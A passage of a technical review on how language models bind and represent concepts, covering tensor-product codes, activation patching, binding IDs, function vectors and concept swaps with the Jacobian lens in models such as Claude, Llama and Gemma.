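Two papers from August 2026 brought this work to large language models. In the broader one, *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) studied seven models, from GPT-2 XL to Gemma-3-27B. A transformer has no single vector for a sentence, so they started with the vector at the full stop, the first position that can draw on every word. They trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the sentence from that vector, then gave the decoder fitted tensor products in place of the vector.

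The decoder still reconstructed every simple sentence, such as "The spy helped the poet". For sentences with varied grammar, roles based on a word's position from both ends of the sentence did better than roles based on its grammatical function, which suggests that the activation at the full stop mostly encodes word order.

The decoder often did better with the fitted vectors than with the real ones, even though it had trained on the real ones. At the middle layer of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, it reconstructed 96% of the complex sentences from the fitted vectors and 71% from the real ones. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model uses the code imperfectly and that the fitted version removes the noise. That may be right, but the fitted vectors also have an advantage. The researchers compute them from the correct words, so a fitted vector includes any word that the model's own vector has lost.

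Because a newly trained decoder can't show what the language model itself uses, the team replaced GPT-OSS-20b's activations for all the varying input tokens, at every layer, and had the model answer from those. The six tasks covered arithmetic, syllogisms, short Python programs and three ways of rewriting sentences. The best results came from assuming that each token's vector represents that token and all earlier ones, with roles specific to the task. With this assumption, accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the unaltered model's on every task.

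Next they edited parts of the input representation:

| Edit | Share of edits that worked |
|---|---|
| Replace a number, so that −2 + 3 × −4 becomes −2 + 8 × −4 | 97.8% |
| Exchange the positions of two numbers | 97.8% |
| Change one element of a Python list | 99% |
| Change which function a program calls | 95% |
| Move a letter from one list to another | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 98.0% |
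| Move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | 89.2% |
| Move a relative clause from the object to the subject | 95.8% |

The first edit should change the answer from −14 to −34. The average over all 31 types of edit was 90.3%, so the types not listed here did worse on average.

Some of these edits replace an item and others change an item's role. To turn "The economists stopped the polite tourists" into "The polite economists stopped the tourists", the experimenter keeps the filler "polite" and changes its role. Changing a role usually required editing the vectors of many tokens. Editing only the word's own vector worked almost as well for replacing an item, but much less often for changing a role. Information about structure seems to spread over more tokens than information about identity. A swap at one token could therefore fail to change a word's role even if the model's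 representation is compositional.

In two of the sentence tasks, edits that respected grammatical structure were accurate, while edits that respected only linear order mostly failed, so word order alone doesn't explain the results. However, the researchers assigned the roles with a parser they wrote, and they didn't study how the model computes them. A good fit also shows only that some code of this kind works, and the network's own code may have fewer distinctions. For example, roles that count from both ends will fit a network that counts only from the left.

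### Combinations left out of the fit

The edits above would also work if the network stored an unrelated vector for each combination of word and position. To test for this, McCoy and colleagues refitted the code without certain combinations, such as C in third place in the letter sequences, and then checked whether it could represent sequences that contained those combinations.

With unrelated vectors, the code would not determine which of the left-out items belonged in which place. If *n* combinations in a sequence were missing, no method could beat choosing their arrangement at random, which would be correct 1/*n*! of the time, or one time in six when three are missing.

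When several combinations were missing, the fitted codes clearly beat this baseline in every case except arithmetic in GPT-OSS-20b and one of the small transformers trained on letter sequences. This is the study's best evidence for real binding, because the fitted equation could succeed only if the network encodes items and positions systematically.

A successful swap doesn't show that the network can handle new combinations. McCoy and colleagues left combinations out of the fitting data, but not out of the network's training. They cite a 2020 experiment by Kim and Linzen in which networks that had seen "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. They suggest that a network may develop a compositional code only for the combinations it has seen. So a swap can reveal reusable parts in a network that still fails Fodor and Pylyshyn's test, which requires it to understand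 "Mary loves John" after learning "John loves Mary".

### Deriving activation patching from the code

Zhang and McCoy, in the other August paper, use the code to explain why ordinary activation patching works. Their base prompt is "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", and the donor has "linguist" in place of "actor". If the activations follow the code, everything except the subject cancels:

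$$h_{\text{donor}}=h_{\text{base}}+W\,\mathrm{vec}\big((f_{\text{linguist}}-f_{\text{actor}})\otimes r_{\text{subject}}\big)$$

Copying the donor's activation into the base run then amounts to changing one filler. An experimenter who has fitted the code can calculate the replacement activation without running the donor prompt.

Zhang and McCoy did this at every layer and token position in OLMo-2-13B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20b. They compared how far the calculated and the copied activations moved the output. The correlation was above 0.999 in all three models, and the average difference between the scores was about 0.001 or less.

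This near-perfect match is less decisive than it looks. Patching has no effect at many sites, so agreement there is easy to achieve. And because only the subject changed, one correction vector per occupation would match the results as well as a tensor product. A small test on held-out combinations, to which the fitted code generalised, bears more directly on binding.

The fit to whole activations was also weaker in language models. For sentences like "the actor will see the chef", the code explained over 90% of the variance in three embedding models, which are built to turn a sentence into one vector. In the three language models, it explained over 60% of the variance at the full stop. Patching can still succeed because the calculation starts from a real activation and changes only the part due to the subject, leaving in place whatever the code doesn't explain.

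All the sentences had the same frame, with 77 possible occupations and five possible verbs, so the roles were easy to specify in advance. Zhang and McCoy leave more varied structures to future work. The patching result therefore doesn't show that an experimenter could calculate a swap between two arbitrary prompts.

### Binding IDs

A prompt can also contain facts that weren't in the model's training data, for instance that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. To answer correctly that Bob lives in Bangkok, the model must have linked Bob to Thailand while processing the prompt. Feng and Steinhardt (2023) propose in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* that it does this with binding IDs, internal tags that mark which items belong together and don't depend on what the items are. Alice and France share one tag, and Bob and Thailand share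 another. When the question mentions Bob, the model retrieves the country with Bob's tag.

"How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?" tests two predictions, mainly in LLaMA-30B. The first, factorizability, is that each item's activation encodes only the item and a tag for the pair it belongs to. Suppose a prompt pairs Alice with France, then Bob with another country, and a donor prompt begins by pairing Carol with Italy. Replacing the activation over "France" with the one over "Italy" should make the model answer that Alice lives in Rome, since both countries have the tag for the first pair. Bob's answer shouldn't change. The model's probabilities followed this pattern. When both the name and the country were replaced, the model answered Rome for Carol and gave the possible answers roughly equal probabilities for Alice.

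For this test, Feng and Steinhardt held the activations over the rest of the context fixed. Otherwise, the new country could have changed the activations at later tokens, and the result would have reflected both what the swapped activation stores and how the model computes the others.

The second prediction, position independence, is that the tag stays with the activation when it moves. Feng and Steinhardt tested this by changing LLaMA's position encoding, which tracks where tokens are, so that the two names' activations appeared to have traded places. If the model matched names to countries by location, the answers would also have traded places, but they barely changed. Moving the countries had a small effect, but it favoured whichever country came later, regardless of which person it belonged to, and the researchers treat this as a separate bias.

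They also exchanged the tags without exchanging the items. If the tag is a vector *b* added to the item's own vector *f*, the activation for country *a* in pair *k* is

$$\Gamma(a,k)=f(a)+b(k)$$

Averaging over many prompts cancels the differences between countries and leaves the difference between the two tags. The team estimated this difference from 500 samples, added it to the first country's activation and subtracted it from the second's. They did the same for the names. The table gives the accuracy measured against the original pairs.

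| Tags exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| Names' tags | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Random guessing would have given about 50% accuracy, so accuracy near zero means that the model had reversed the pairs. Exchanging both sets of tags restores the original matches. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, and accuracy stayed at 97% or above.

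The tags also worked across tasks. The team removed the tags from the capitals task and inserted tags estimated from the same task or from other tasks. The prompt contained three pairs, so chance accuracy was 33%. Accuracy was 88% with the task's own tags, 80% with tags from a task about fruits and 71% with tags from one about coloured shapes, but only 47% with tags from a task with short biographies. Inserting a vector of zeros gave 30%.

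Mixtures of tags often worked as tags too, but the model confused two pairs if their tags were too similar. The mechanism appeared in every sufficiently large Pythia and LLaMA model tested. Feng and Steinhardt found one question-answering task for which the model used a different method, which they call direct binding.

Binding IDs add the tag to the item, while tensor products multiply the item by its role. Addition is enough here because each item has its own token. If a model added both countries and both tags into one vector, the total would be the same whichever country had which tag, so a model that keeps several bindings at one token needs more than addition. *Slot Machines* (2026) found that models represent several entities at a single token, with a slot for a previously mentioned entity among them. The study's non-frontier models struggled with a task that seemed to require several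 bindings at one token, but newer frontier models could do it.

### Order, names and pointers

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, argue that the tag mostly records order. They gave Llama-2-7B prompts that listed seven objects and the box each one was in, starting with coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. They then asked what Box Z contained. In the middle layers, the boxes' activations lined up along one direction in the order the boxes were listed.

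Moving Box Z's activation one step along this direction changed the answer from "coffee" to "stone", and two steps changed it to "map". But the answer didn't always advance one item per step. Three steps still gave "map", and four gave "string", skipping the next item, "coat".

In these prompts, a box's order normally goes together with its token position, since the second box also comes later in the text. The team separated the two by adding filler such as "I will find out that" at the start, which moves every box to a later token without changing their order. The activation's value along the direction correlated strongly with the box's order and almost not at all with the length of the filler.

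This fits with position independence. The model assigns an item's order when it first reads the item, and that order stays in the activation even if an experimenter moves the activation. But Dai and colleagues found the same direction when the text listed boxes and objects without saying what was in what. They conclude that the direction mainly records order and doesn't mark a relation. The model appears to retrieve the relation by matching order.

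*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describes the retrieval in more detail. The model first creates an order tag at an early token. One copy of the tag serves as an address and sits next to the information the model will need later (the payload). Another copy serves as a pointer at the token where the model will need that information. An attention head matches the pointer to the address and brings the payload forward. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes it as a common finding that models rely on this kind of order information, which doesn't depend on what the items are.

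Longer lists complicate this account. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, designed a swap that gives a different answer for each way a model might find the right item. The two prompts are:

- **Base:** Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
- **Donor:** Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

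Without intervention, the answers are "tea" and "pie". The experimenter copies the residual-stream vector at the donor's last token into the base run, just before the layers where the model retrieves the answer.

| What the copied vector holds | Value in the donor | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| The pair's place in the list | Second | jam |
| The name in the question | Ann | ale |
| A pointer to the answer's own token | Pie | pie |
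| Nothing the model uses | None | tea |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the first three mechanisms positional, lexical and reflexive. The pointer is needed because these models can't pass information from later tokens to earlier ones. When asked who loves tea, a model can't find "tea" stored at the earlier token "Tim", so it has to retrieve a pointer to "Tim" first.

The last-token vector could also produce "pie" because the model had already worked out its answer. The main swap can't rule this out, so the team ran a further experiment, which supported the pointer explanation.

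When Gemma-2-2B was given 20 groups of items, a group's place in the list controlled the answer near the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, place accounted for only about 20% of the answers, and the other two mechanisms mattered more. Many of the remaining answers came from places near the predicted one, which suggests that the model had approximate information about position. The pattern held in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. A causal model that combined all three mechanisms matched the models' next-token probabilities with 95% agreement.

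This doesn't overturn the binding-ID results, because in a prompt with two pairs, every pair is either first or last, where order works best. Feng and Steinhardt's factorizability test also makes a purely name-based account unlikely for such prompts. The replacement country came from a prompt about different people, yet the model still assigned it to Alice. If the country's activation had identified its owner by name, the model should have failed to answer the question about Alice. Finding out how a model handles longer lists requires testing the middle of the list as well, with donors that separate position, name and answer.

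### How training affects the mechanism

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch to find out when such tags appear. In their main task, the network sees three tokens in the pattern ABA or ABB and has to complete a second example with the same pattern. After "red blue blue, cat dog", the right answer is "dog".

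The third token shows which pattern applies. For each pattern, Li and Webb averaged the activations at that token across 1,000 prompts. In new prompts, they subtracted the average for the prompt's pattern and added the average for the other. The flip rate is the share of prompts in which the network gave the answer for the other pattern. It should be high if the network represents the pattern separately from the particular tokens.

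| Change to the training data | Flip rate with less variety | Flip rate with more variety |
|---|---|---|
| From 200 to 100,000 examples | Near 0% | 100% |
| From 50 to 500 or more different tokens | 0% | Close to 100% |
| From 2 to 10 patterns, with 100 tokens | 5% | 95% |
| From tokens that appear only as A or only as B to tokens that can be either | Near 0% | 98% |

In the last comparison, the networks in both conditions did almost perfectly on ordinary test prompts, so accuracy did not show that one network had learned a reusable pattern while the other had learned which tokens usually play which part. With few different tokens, the networks that relied on such associations failed when Li and Webb reversed the tokens' parts.

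Li and Webb measured these flip rates when a network first became accurate. Some networks with few tokens began with a statistical shortcut and developed a high flip rate only after much more training. A failed swap early in training may therefore be weak evidence about the network's final mechanism.

A plain MLP with no attention also reached a flip rate of 100%, so the result doesn't require a transformer. The MLP took about twice as many training steps to learn the task.

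Similar effects appeared in a binding task with prompts such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the answer is "tall". Exchanging the average vectors for "first pair" and "second pair" at the last token flipped 100% of answers when tokens could serve as either names or attributes, and 44% when each token could serve as only one of these. The vectors were calculated from one half of the names and tested on the other half, so their effect carried over to new names.

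Another of their swaps uses the prompts "Alice friendly Bob tall Alice" and "Bob tall Alice friendly Alice", which should both continue with "friendly". If an attention head's output at the last token of the first prompt carries the tag for the first pair, copying it into the second prompt should change the answer to "tall", which neither prompt normally gives. If the output carries "Alice" or "friendly" instead, the answer should stay the same. Two heads in the first layer had the effect predicted for the tag.

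Still, every prompt in this task has the same five-token layout, so the first pair always occupies the first two tokens. The swaps therefore don't show whether the tag represents "first pair" or "tokens one and two". Adding filler words of different lengths, as Dai and colleagues did, would distinguish these possibilities. The networks also lacked some of the attention heads that large language models use to apply a pattern to new examples, so their solution is only partly the same as the one in large language models.

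## Testing abstraction by using one representation in many contexts

Li and Webb's binding prompts all had the same layout, so they couldn't show whether a tag is abstract enough to keep its meaning in very different prompts. To test this, an experimenter makes the same replacement in several prompts that use the content differently, and predicts a different answer for each. For example, if the replacement changes the represented country from France to China, the model should complete "The capital of France is" with "Beijing", "most people in France speak" with "Chinese", and "France is on the continent of" with "Asia".

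Testing a vector on several questions rules out explanations that a single question leaves open. For example, a vector from a prompt about China's capital may already contain the answer "Beijing". Even if it didn't represent China in any general way, it would pass a test that asks for the capital, but it would fail one where the right answer is "Chinese".

### Moving a task between prompts

Early tests of this kind transferred representations of tasks rather than objects. Given "hot: cold, big: small, tall:", a language model infers from the examples that it should name the opposite. Hendel and colleagues (2023) and Todd and colleagues (2024) showed that inserting activations from such a prompt while the model processes a new prompt can make it perform the same task there. They called these activations task vectors and function vectors, respectively.

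*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* builds on this work with the same ABA and ABB patterns as Li and Webb. Gemma 2-2B completes an ABA pattern correctly 17% of the time after one example and 99% of the time after ten. In the main experiment, the donor prompt has ten examples and the base prompt has only the last of them. Earlier research found three groups of attention heads for this task. One group represents words as variables (A or B), another continues the pattern over those variables, and the last retrieves the actual word. Copying the outputs of all three groups from the donor raised accuracy from 17% to 88%.

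That figure probably overstates how much of the rule the copying transferred, because the retrieval heads may carry the answer word itself. Copying only those heads gave 67%. A cleaner test copies only the pattern heads, from donors that use the same rule but different words, so that the donor's answer would be wrong in the base prompt. The table gives accuracy on ABA prompts with one example.

| Model | No patch | Donor with the same words | Donor with different words | Random heads |
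|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B | 17% | 71% | 54% | 9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60% | 83% | 83% | 67% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27% | 83% | 56% | 30% |

Changing the words made no difference in Llama, which suggests that its pattern heads carry the rule in a form that doesn't depend on the words. The donor with different words produced only 69% of the gain in Gemma and 52% in Qwen, so their heads seem to carry something specific to the words as well.

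A function vector represents each rule as one fixed vector. To build it, the study averaged the outputs of 29 attention heads over ten-example prompts that Gemma got right, then added the averages. Inserting the vector at layer 12 of prompts with no examples raised ABA accuracy from 1% to 86%, while random vectors of the same length gave 0%. However, the vector had to be multiplied by 25. Accuracy reached only 2% with the original vector, so the injection doesn't closely reproduce what happens in an ordinary run. The effect also depended on retrieval heads in later layers, since silencing them reduced accuracy to 13%.

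The same vector works for many pairs of words, which is one kind of abstraction. But each prompt requires the same operation, completing a pattern. The France example is a more demanding test because several different operations have to use the same content.

### The Jacobian lens

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) ran that broader test on Anthropic's Claude models. The title refers to a neuroscience theory that information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared "workspace" that many brain processes can read. The team asked whether language models have a small set of representations with a similar function, and took no position on whether models have experiences.

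They needed a vector for each concept that didn't depend on one particular prompt. For this they used the Jacobian, a table of how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. For layer ℓ, they calculated an average:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The fraction measures how a small change in the residual stream at layer ℓ and position *t* affects the final residual stream at the same or a later position *t′*. The average covers many positions and a thousand prompts of ordinary text. Multiplying by the unembedding matrix *W*<sub>U</sub> converts these effects into changes in token scores. Each row of *W*<sub>U</sub>*J*<sub>ℓ</sub> is the "J-lens vector" for one token, the direction that, on average, makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later.

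Averaging removes effects specific to particular prompts. If a change raises the score for "spider" by 2 in every prompt, the average effect is 2. If it raises the score by 2 in half of the prompts and lowers it by 2 in the other half, the average is 0 and the lens does not detect the effect.

Comparing an activation with all the J-lens vectors gives a ranked list of words. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list from the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 includes "spider", although that word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. *J-Space* (2026), a walkthrough of the method, reports a similar result for Gemma 3 4B, where "spiders" ranked first in layers 22 to 24 of 34.

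The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so unrestricted combinations of J-lens vectors could produce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the "J-space" as the activations that a small number of these vectors, usually at most 25, can produce with positive weights. The J-space part of an activation never accounted for more than 10% of the variance.

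### Exchanging two concepts within one run

Unlike an ordinary swap, the J-lens swap needs no donor run. It measures how much of each of two concepts the base activation contains, then exchanges the two amounts. If *V* has the vectors for the source concept *s* and the target concept *t* as its columns, the swap is

$$c=V^{\dagger}h,\qquad h_{\text{patched}}=h+V\big(\sigma(c)-c\big)$$

Here *V*<sup>†</sup> is the pseudoinverse, which finds the amounts *c* that best reproduce the activation, and σ exchanges them.

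For example, take the invented vectors *v*<sub>spider</sub> = (1, 0, 0) and *v*<sub>ant</sub> = (1, 1, 0), and the activation *h* = (5, 1, 7). The activation contains 4 of "spider", 1 of "ant", and a remainder of (0, 0, 7). After the exchange it contains 1 of "spider" and 4 of "ant":

$$h_{\text{patched}}=1\,(1,0,0)+4\,(1,1,0)+(0,0,7)=(5,4,7)$$

The 7 stays the same because both vectors are zero in that coordinate. The method uses a pseudoinverse because the two vectors overlap. Simple dot products with *h* would give 5 for "spider" and 6 for "ant", and the overlap alone would make "ant" look stronger.

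Writing out the change shows when a swap can have an effect:

$$h_{\text{patched}}-h=(c_s-c_t)\,(v_t-v_s)$$

If neither concept is strongly present, the first bracket is close to zero and the swap barely changes the activation. A failure is then weak evidence about how the model uses the concept.

The team also tried doubling the change. In the example, that would give (5, 7, 7), which contains −2 of "spider" and 7 of "ant". A double-strength swap is closer to steering, in which an experimenter pushes an activation along a chosen direction. It is no longer an exchange, because the original activation did not contain 7 of either concept.

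### Changing an unspoken step

Replacing Sonnet 4.5's representation of "spider" with that of "ant" at every token position changed its answer from 8 to 6. In another test, the model followed the line "The soldier marched into the night," with a line ending in "coming fight". Replacing the representation of "fight" with that of "light" changed the ending to "morning light", so the planned rhyme had influenced the word before it.

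In one example, a Chinese prompt asked for the opposite of "small", and the lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer. Swapping the vectors for those English words with the vectors for "long" and "longer" changed the answer from the Chinese word for "big" to the one for "long". The vectors for English words could therefore change the concept while the model kept answering in Chinese. A single prompt can't show how often this works, but Gurnee and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that multilingual models do some of their processing in a shared format close to English.

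To measure how often swaps succeed, they used 50 two-step factual questions whose unspoken intermediate step was known. They replaced the concept in that step with a random one from the same category and counted a success if the model's top choice became the answer that fits the new concept. The swap succeeded in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps along directions from the logit lens, or from a version of it with trained adjustments for each layer, succeeded substantially less often.

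A simpler explanation for the spider result is that the swap inserted the answer directly, since the vector for "spider" might contain a little of "8" and the vector for "ant" a little of "6". To test this, the team also tried swapping the vectors for the two answers. If the concept swap worked by inserting the answer, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. In successful trials on Sonnet 4.5, the concept swap took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier. This suggests that the model typically used the new concept to work out the answer, although a median can't rule out that the swap inserted the answer directly in some prompts.

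### Using one swap for several questions

Gurnee and colleagues exchanged the vectors for France and China in the same way in prompts asking about a country's capital, language and continent, and the model answered all three questions as if they were about China. This makes it less plausible that the vector for China contains a hidden answer, because it would have to contain all three answers and the model would still have to pick the right one.

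The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words. Each category had four items and four questions, which gives 12 ordered pairs per question and 192 trials in total. The predicted answer came first in 76 trials (40%), or 101 (53%) at double strength. *J-Space* treats this as meaningful evidence that different operations reuse a concept, but not that the concept fully controls the answer, which seems fair. The total counts each question separately, so it doesn't show how often a pair passed all four questions, which would be the most direct measure of abstraction.

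Most failures occurred when the original concept was weakly present before the swap. The team measured how strongly a concept was present by the cosine similarity (which ignores vector length) between the activation and the concept's J-lens vector. Countries had the highest similarity and swapped most reliably, while number words had the lowest and swapped poorly.

Gurnee and colleagues offer two explanations for the number words. The model may process small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in a way that doesn't match the vectors for those words. In another experiment, they asked Sonnet 4.5 for the length of a line of text, and it answered 46. Exchanging the vectors for counts in the forties with those for counts in the sixties changed the answer to 65. When they asked for the first letter of the count instead, the same swap changed "F" to "S". So the model doesn't keep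 every number outside the J-space, though it may treat small number words differently.

Another limitation is that J-lens vectors exist only for single tokens, and many names take several. Averaging the model's activations at the end of passages that lead up to a word, then adjusting the average to separate that word from others, gives a substitute vector. With these vectors, replacing Tchaikovsky with Beethoven changed the model's answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. Swapping the J-lens vectors of the names' first tokens didn't work. The substitute handled long and short names about equally well, but it sometimes picked up the final answer too early instead of the intermediate step.

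### Comparing the J-space with the rest of the activation

These successes don't show that the J-space is special, since a representation of the same concept outside it might work just as well. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by building concept vectors without the lens and splitting each into a J-space part and a remainder.

In one experiment, the researchers asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They made a vector for each concept without using the lens, by taking the activation after "Tell me about" and the concept, then subtracting the average activation for 100 other concepts. The J-space part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance. The other experiment used 90 two-step questions. Its vectors came from varied prompts that implied the same concept without naming it, and the J-space part accounted for about 10% to 15% of the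 variance.

| Part exchanged | Naming an item: new item in the top five | Two-step question: new answer first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-lens coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The last row tests whether the remainder acts on its own. After the remainder is swapped, later layers could compute the new concept and write it into the J-space. Holding the relevant coordinates at their original values prevents this, and doing so removed most of the effect.

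The naming result partly follows from the method, because the lens selects directions by their effect on what the model will output. The result for two-step questions is more informative, because the model never outputs the concept the team swapped.

In the naming experiment, the team scaled every change to the same length. The J-space part has 6% to 7% of the variance, and so only about a quarter of the whole vector's length. Scaling therefore made it much larger relative to the remainder than it is in an ordinary run. The experiment shows that the J-space direction is more effective at a given size, but it doesn't directly show which part contributes more at its natural size.

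### Tasks that the swap leaves unchanged

Even if many operations read the J-space, some may not. To look for these, Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish without naming the language, then swapped the vectors for "Spanish" and "French" over the tokens of the question.

| Task | Without the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
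| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language (a French sentence was added) | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the swap changed the answers to the report and inference questions almost every time. It had little effect when the model continued the passage or detected the French sentence. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all the tasks, so its presence alone didn't determine whether the model used it.

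The team describes the unaffected tasks as automatic. But the swap covered only the question, so the model could still get the language from the Spanish words in the passage. The result shows only that the model can continue the text without the label "Spanish" at the question's tokens, not that it can do so without the J-space at all.

The line-length experiment avoids this problem by making the swap at every position. Across 11 passages, the swap changed the model's answers when the question required the count, but it didn't change where the model broke lines when continuing the text. However, the lens showed almost no numbers when the model was only continuing the text. By the formula above, swapping two concepts that are barely present does almost nothing, so the failed swap adds little evidence. The more useful evidence is that the model broke lines at about the right place without any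 visible count in the J-space.

A broader test removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position, except those for tokens the model was about to output. At the strongest setting, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while scores on sentiment classification and multiple-choice knowledge questions hardly changed. Performance on maths problems fell less if the model could write out its working. This fits the idea that the J-space holds intermediate results that the model would otherwise have to write down.

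### A case where the remainder controls the answer

Kawada and Kellis (2026) got the opposite result in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*. They studied how a model responds when a tool or a user supplies an answer. For example, a calculator might report that 4 × 28 + 15 is 137, when the correct answer is 127. The model can adopt the reported value or give a different answer.

They recorded activations from a run that adopts the supplied value and from one that doesn't. At the position that matters for the decision, they rebuilt each activation from 25 J-lens vectors. Writing *P*(*h*) for the rebuilt part, they exchanged only the J-space part with

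$$h_{\text{J-space}}=h_{\text{adopt}}+P(h_{\text{reject}})-P(h_{\text{adopt}})$$

They also exchanged either the remainder alone or the whole activation. The table shows for how many of 60 items the model gave the supplied value.

| Part exchanged | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28 | 25 |
| Whole activation | 0 | 13 |
| J-space part | 28 | 25 |
| Remainder | 0 | 15 |
| Random subspace | 28 | 25 |

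Exchanging the remainder had the same effect as exchanging everything in Llama, and 83% of that effect in Qwen. Exchanging the J-space part changed no answers in either model, and this pattern held with anywhere from 5 to 200 J-lens vectors. At a token where the model could have detected an error, the J-space part contained words that looked like a verdict, including "but", "incorrectly" and "instead", yet these words did not control the decision.

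But how much of the effect each part produces depends on how the experimenter divides the activation. Kawada and Kellis repeated the test in Llama with the 25 largest sparse-autoencoder features in place of the J-lens vectors. Exchanging those features produced 75% of the full effect, and exchanging the rest of the activation also produced most of it. A strong effect from one part therefore doesn't mean that the other is irrelevant.

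### What might explain the disagreement

Gurnee and colleagues replaced a named concept, such as China, whereas Kawada and Kellis replaced whatever distinguished adopting an answer from rejecting it. There may be no word whose J-lens vector represents that difference.

The mathematics of the lens supports this explanation. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and Toni J.B., 2026) shows that the lens favours directions along which small changes grow across layers, remain roughly constant across token positions and have consistent effects in different contexts. A country's identity could plausibly have these properties, but a decision about one supplied number at one position might not, so the lens could miss that decision even if it had a large effect on the answer.

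The sizes of the two parts probably matter as well, since Kawada and Kellis exchanged them at their natural sizes. If the J-space part holds no more than about 10% of the variance in their models, as in Claude, exchanging the remainder is close to exchanging everything, so an effect would be expected. Size doesn't fully explain why exchanging the J-space part changed no answers, though measuring the logit difference might have revealed a smaller effect.

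Gurnee and colleagues' own theory allows for a different explanation, since adopting a supplied answer could instead be automatic. Kawada and Kellis found that models often adopt answers without using their ability to check them. In a set of logic problems, models adopted 93% to 100% of the invalid answers they had rejected when asked only to check them. But Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge they can't predict which tasks will use the J-space. If researchers call a task automatic only after a swap fails, the theory can fit almost any result.

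The kind of answer could also matter, since number words swapped worst of any category in Claude. But the line-length swaps succeeded, so this can't be the whole explanation.

J-lens vectors can also control what smaller models output. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tested 19 language models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. In 18 of them, adding a word's J-lens vector about halfway through the network made that word the top output for 92% to 100% of words. The exception was Qwen3-8B, at 52%, but it reached 98.7% when the vector was added at 73% of the network's depth. Forcing a word into the output is an easier test than redirecting a decision, though, so this doesn't show that small models use the J-space for reasoning as Claude does.

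The studies also differed in how many token positions they changed. Gurnee and colleagues made most of their exchanges at every position, and *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) does the same in models that run the same layers several times. Kawada and Kellis changed only one position. Information at other positions could have limited the effect of their J-space swap, but in Llama, exchanging the whole activation at that one position eliminated every adoption of the supplied value, so the information that controlled the decision must have been available there.

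Most likely, some concepts in the J-space serve many operations, while other content that controls answers lies outside it. That would be consistent with the France swap, but not with the view that a model makes all its deliberate decisions in the J-space. A direct comparison would run both kinds of swap on the same model, with changes of equal size and at natural size, and measure logit differences as well as changed answers. It should include two-step questions to check that the J-space swap works in that model.

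## Moving an activation to a different layer or position

Most of the swaps so far put each activation back at the layer and position it came from, so later layers received the kind of vector they usually process. A splice moves the activation to a different layer or position, where later layers may not be able to use its format even if it contains the right content.

Activations may not work well when moved to a different layer. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors entering GPT-J's MLP blocks on related questions and found that vectors from different layers were much less alike than vectors from the same layer. They attribute this to mismatched formats, although the content also changes from layer to layer.

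### How to make a splice

A splice follows the same steps as a swap, except that the donor vector comes from layer *s* and position *i* and goes into layer *t* and position *j*. The donor and base prompts may be the same.

$$h^{(t)}_{j,\,\text{base}} \leftarrow h^{(s)}_{i,\,\text{donor}}$$

A forward splice, for example from layer 10 to layer 20, skips layers 11 to 20 at that position. A backward splice from layer 20 to layer 10 sends the vector through those layers a second time. The result therefore doesn't depend only on whether the two layers use the same format. A forward splice can fail because it skips necessary computation, and a backward splice can succeed because the extra processing helps.

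Vector size is a problem only when moving activations between networks. Ghandeharioun and colleagues learned a map from Vicuna 7B's vector space to that of the larger Vicuna 13B so that they could patch activations from one into the other. GPT-2 adds position information to each token's vector at the start, so a vector moved to another position carries traces of its old one. Llama models apply position inside attention instead, so a moved vector takes on its new position there, but it can still carry the order information that Dai and colleagues found.

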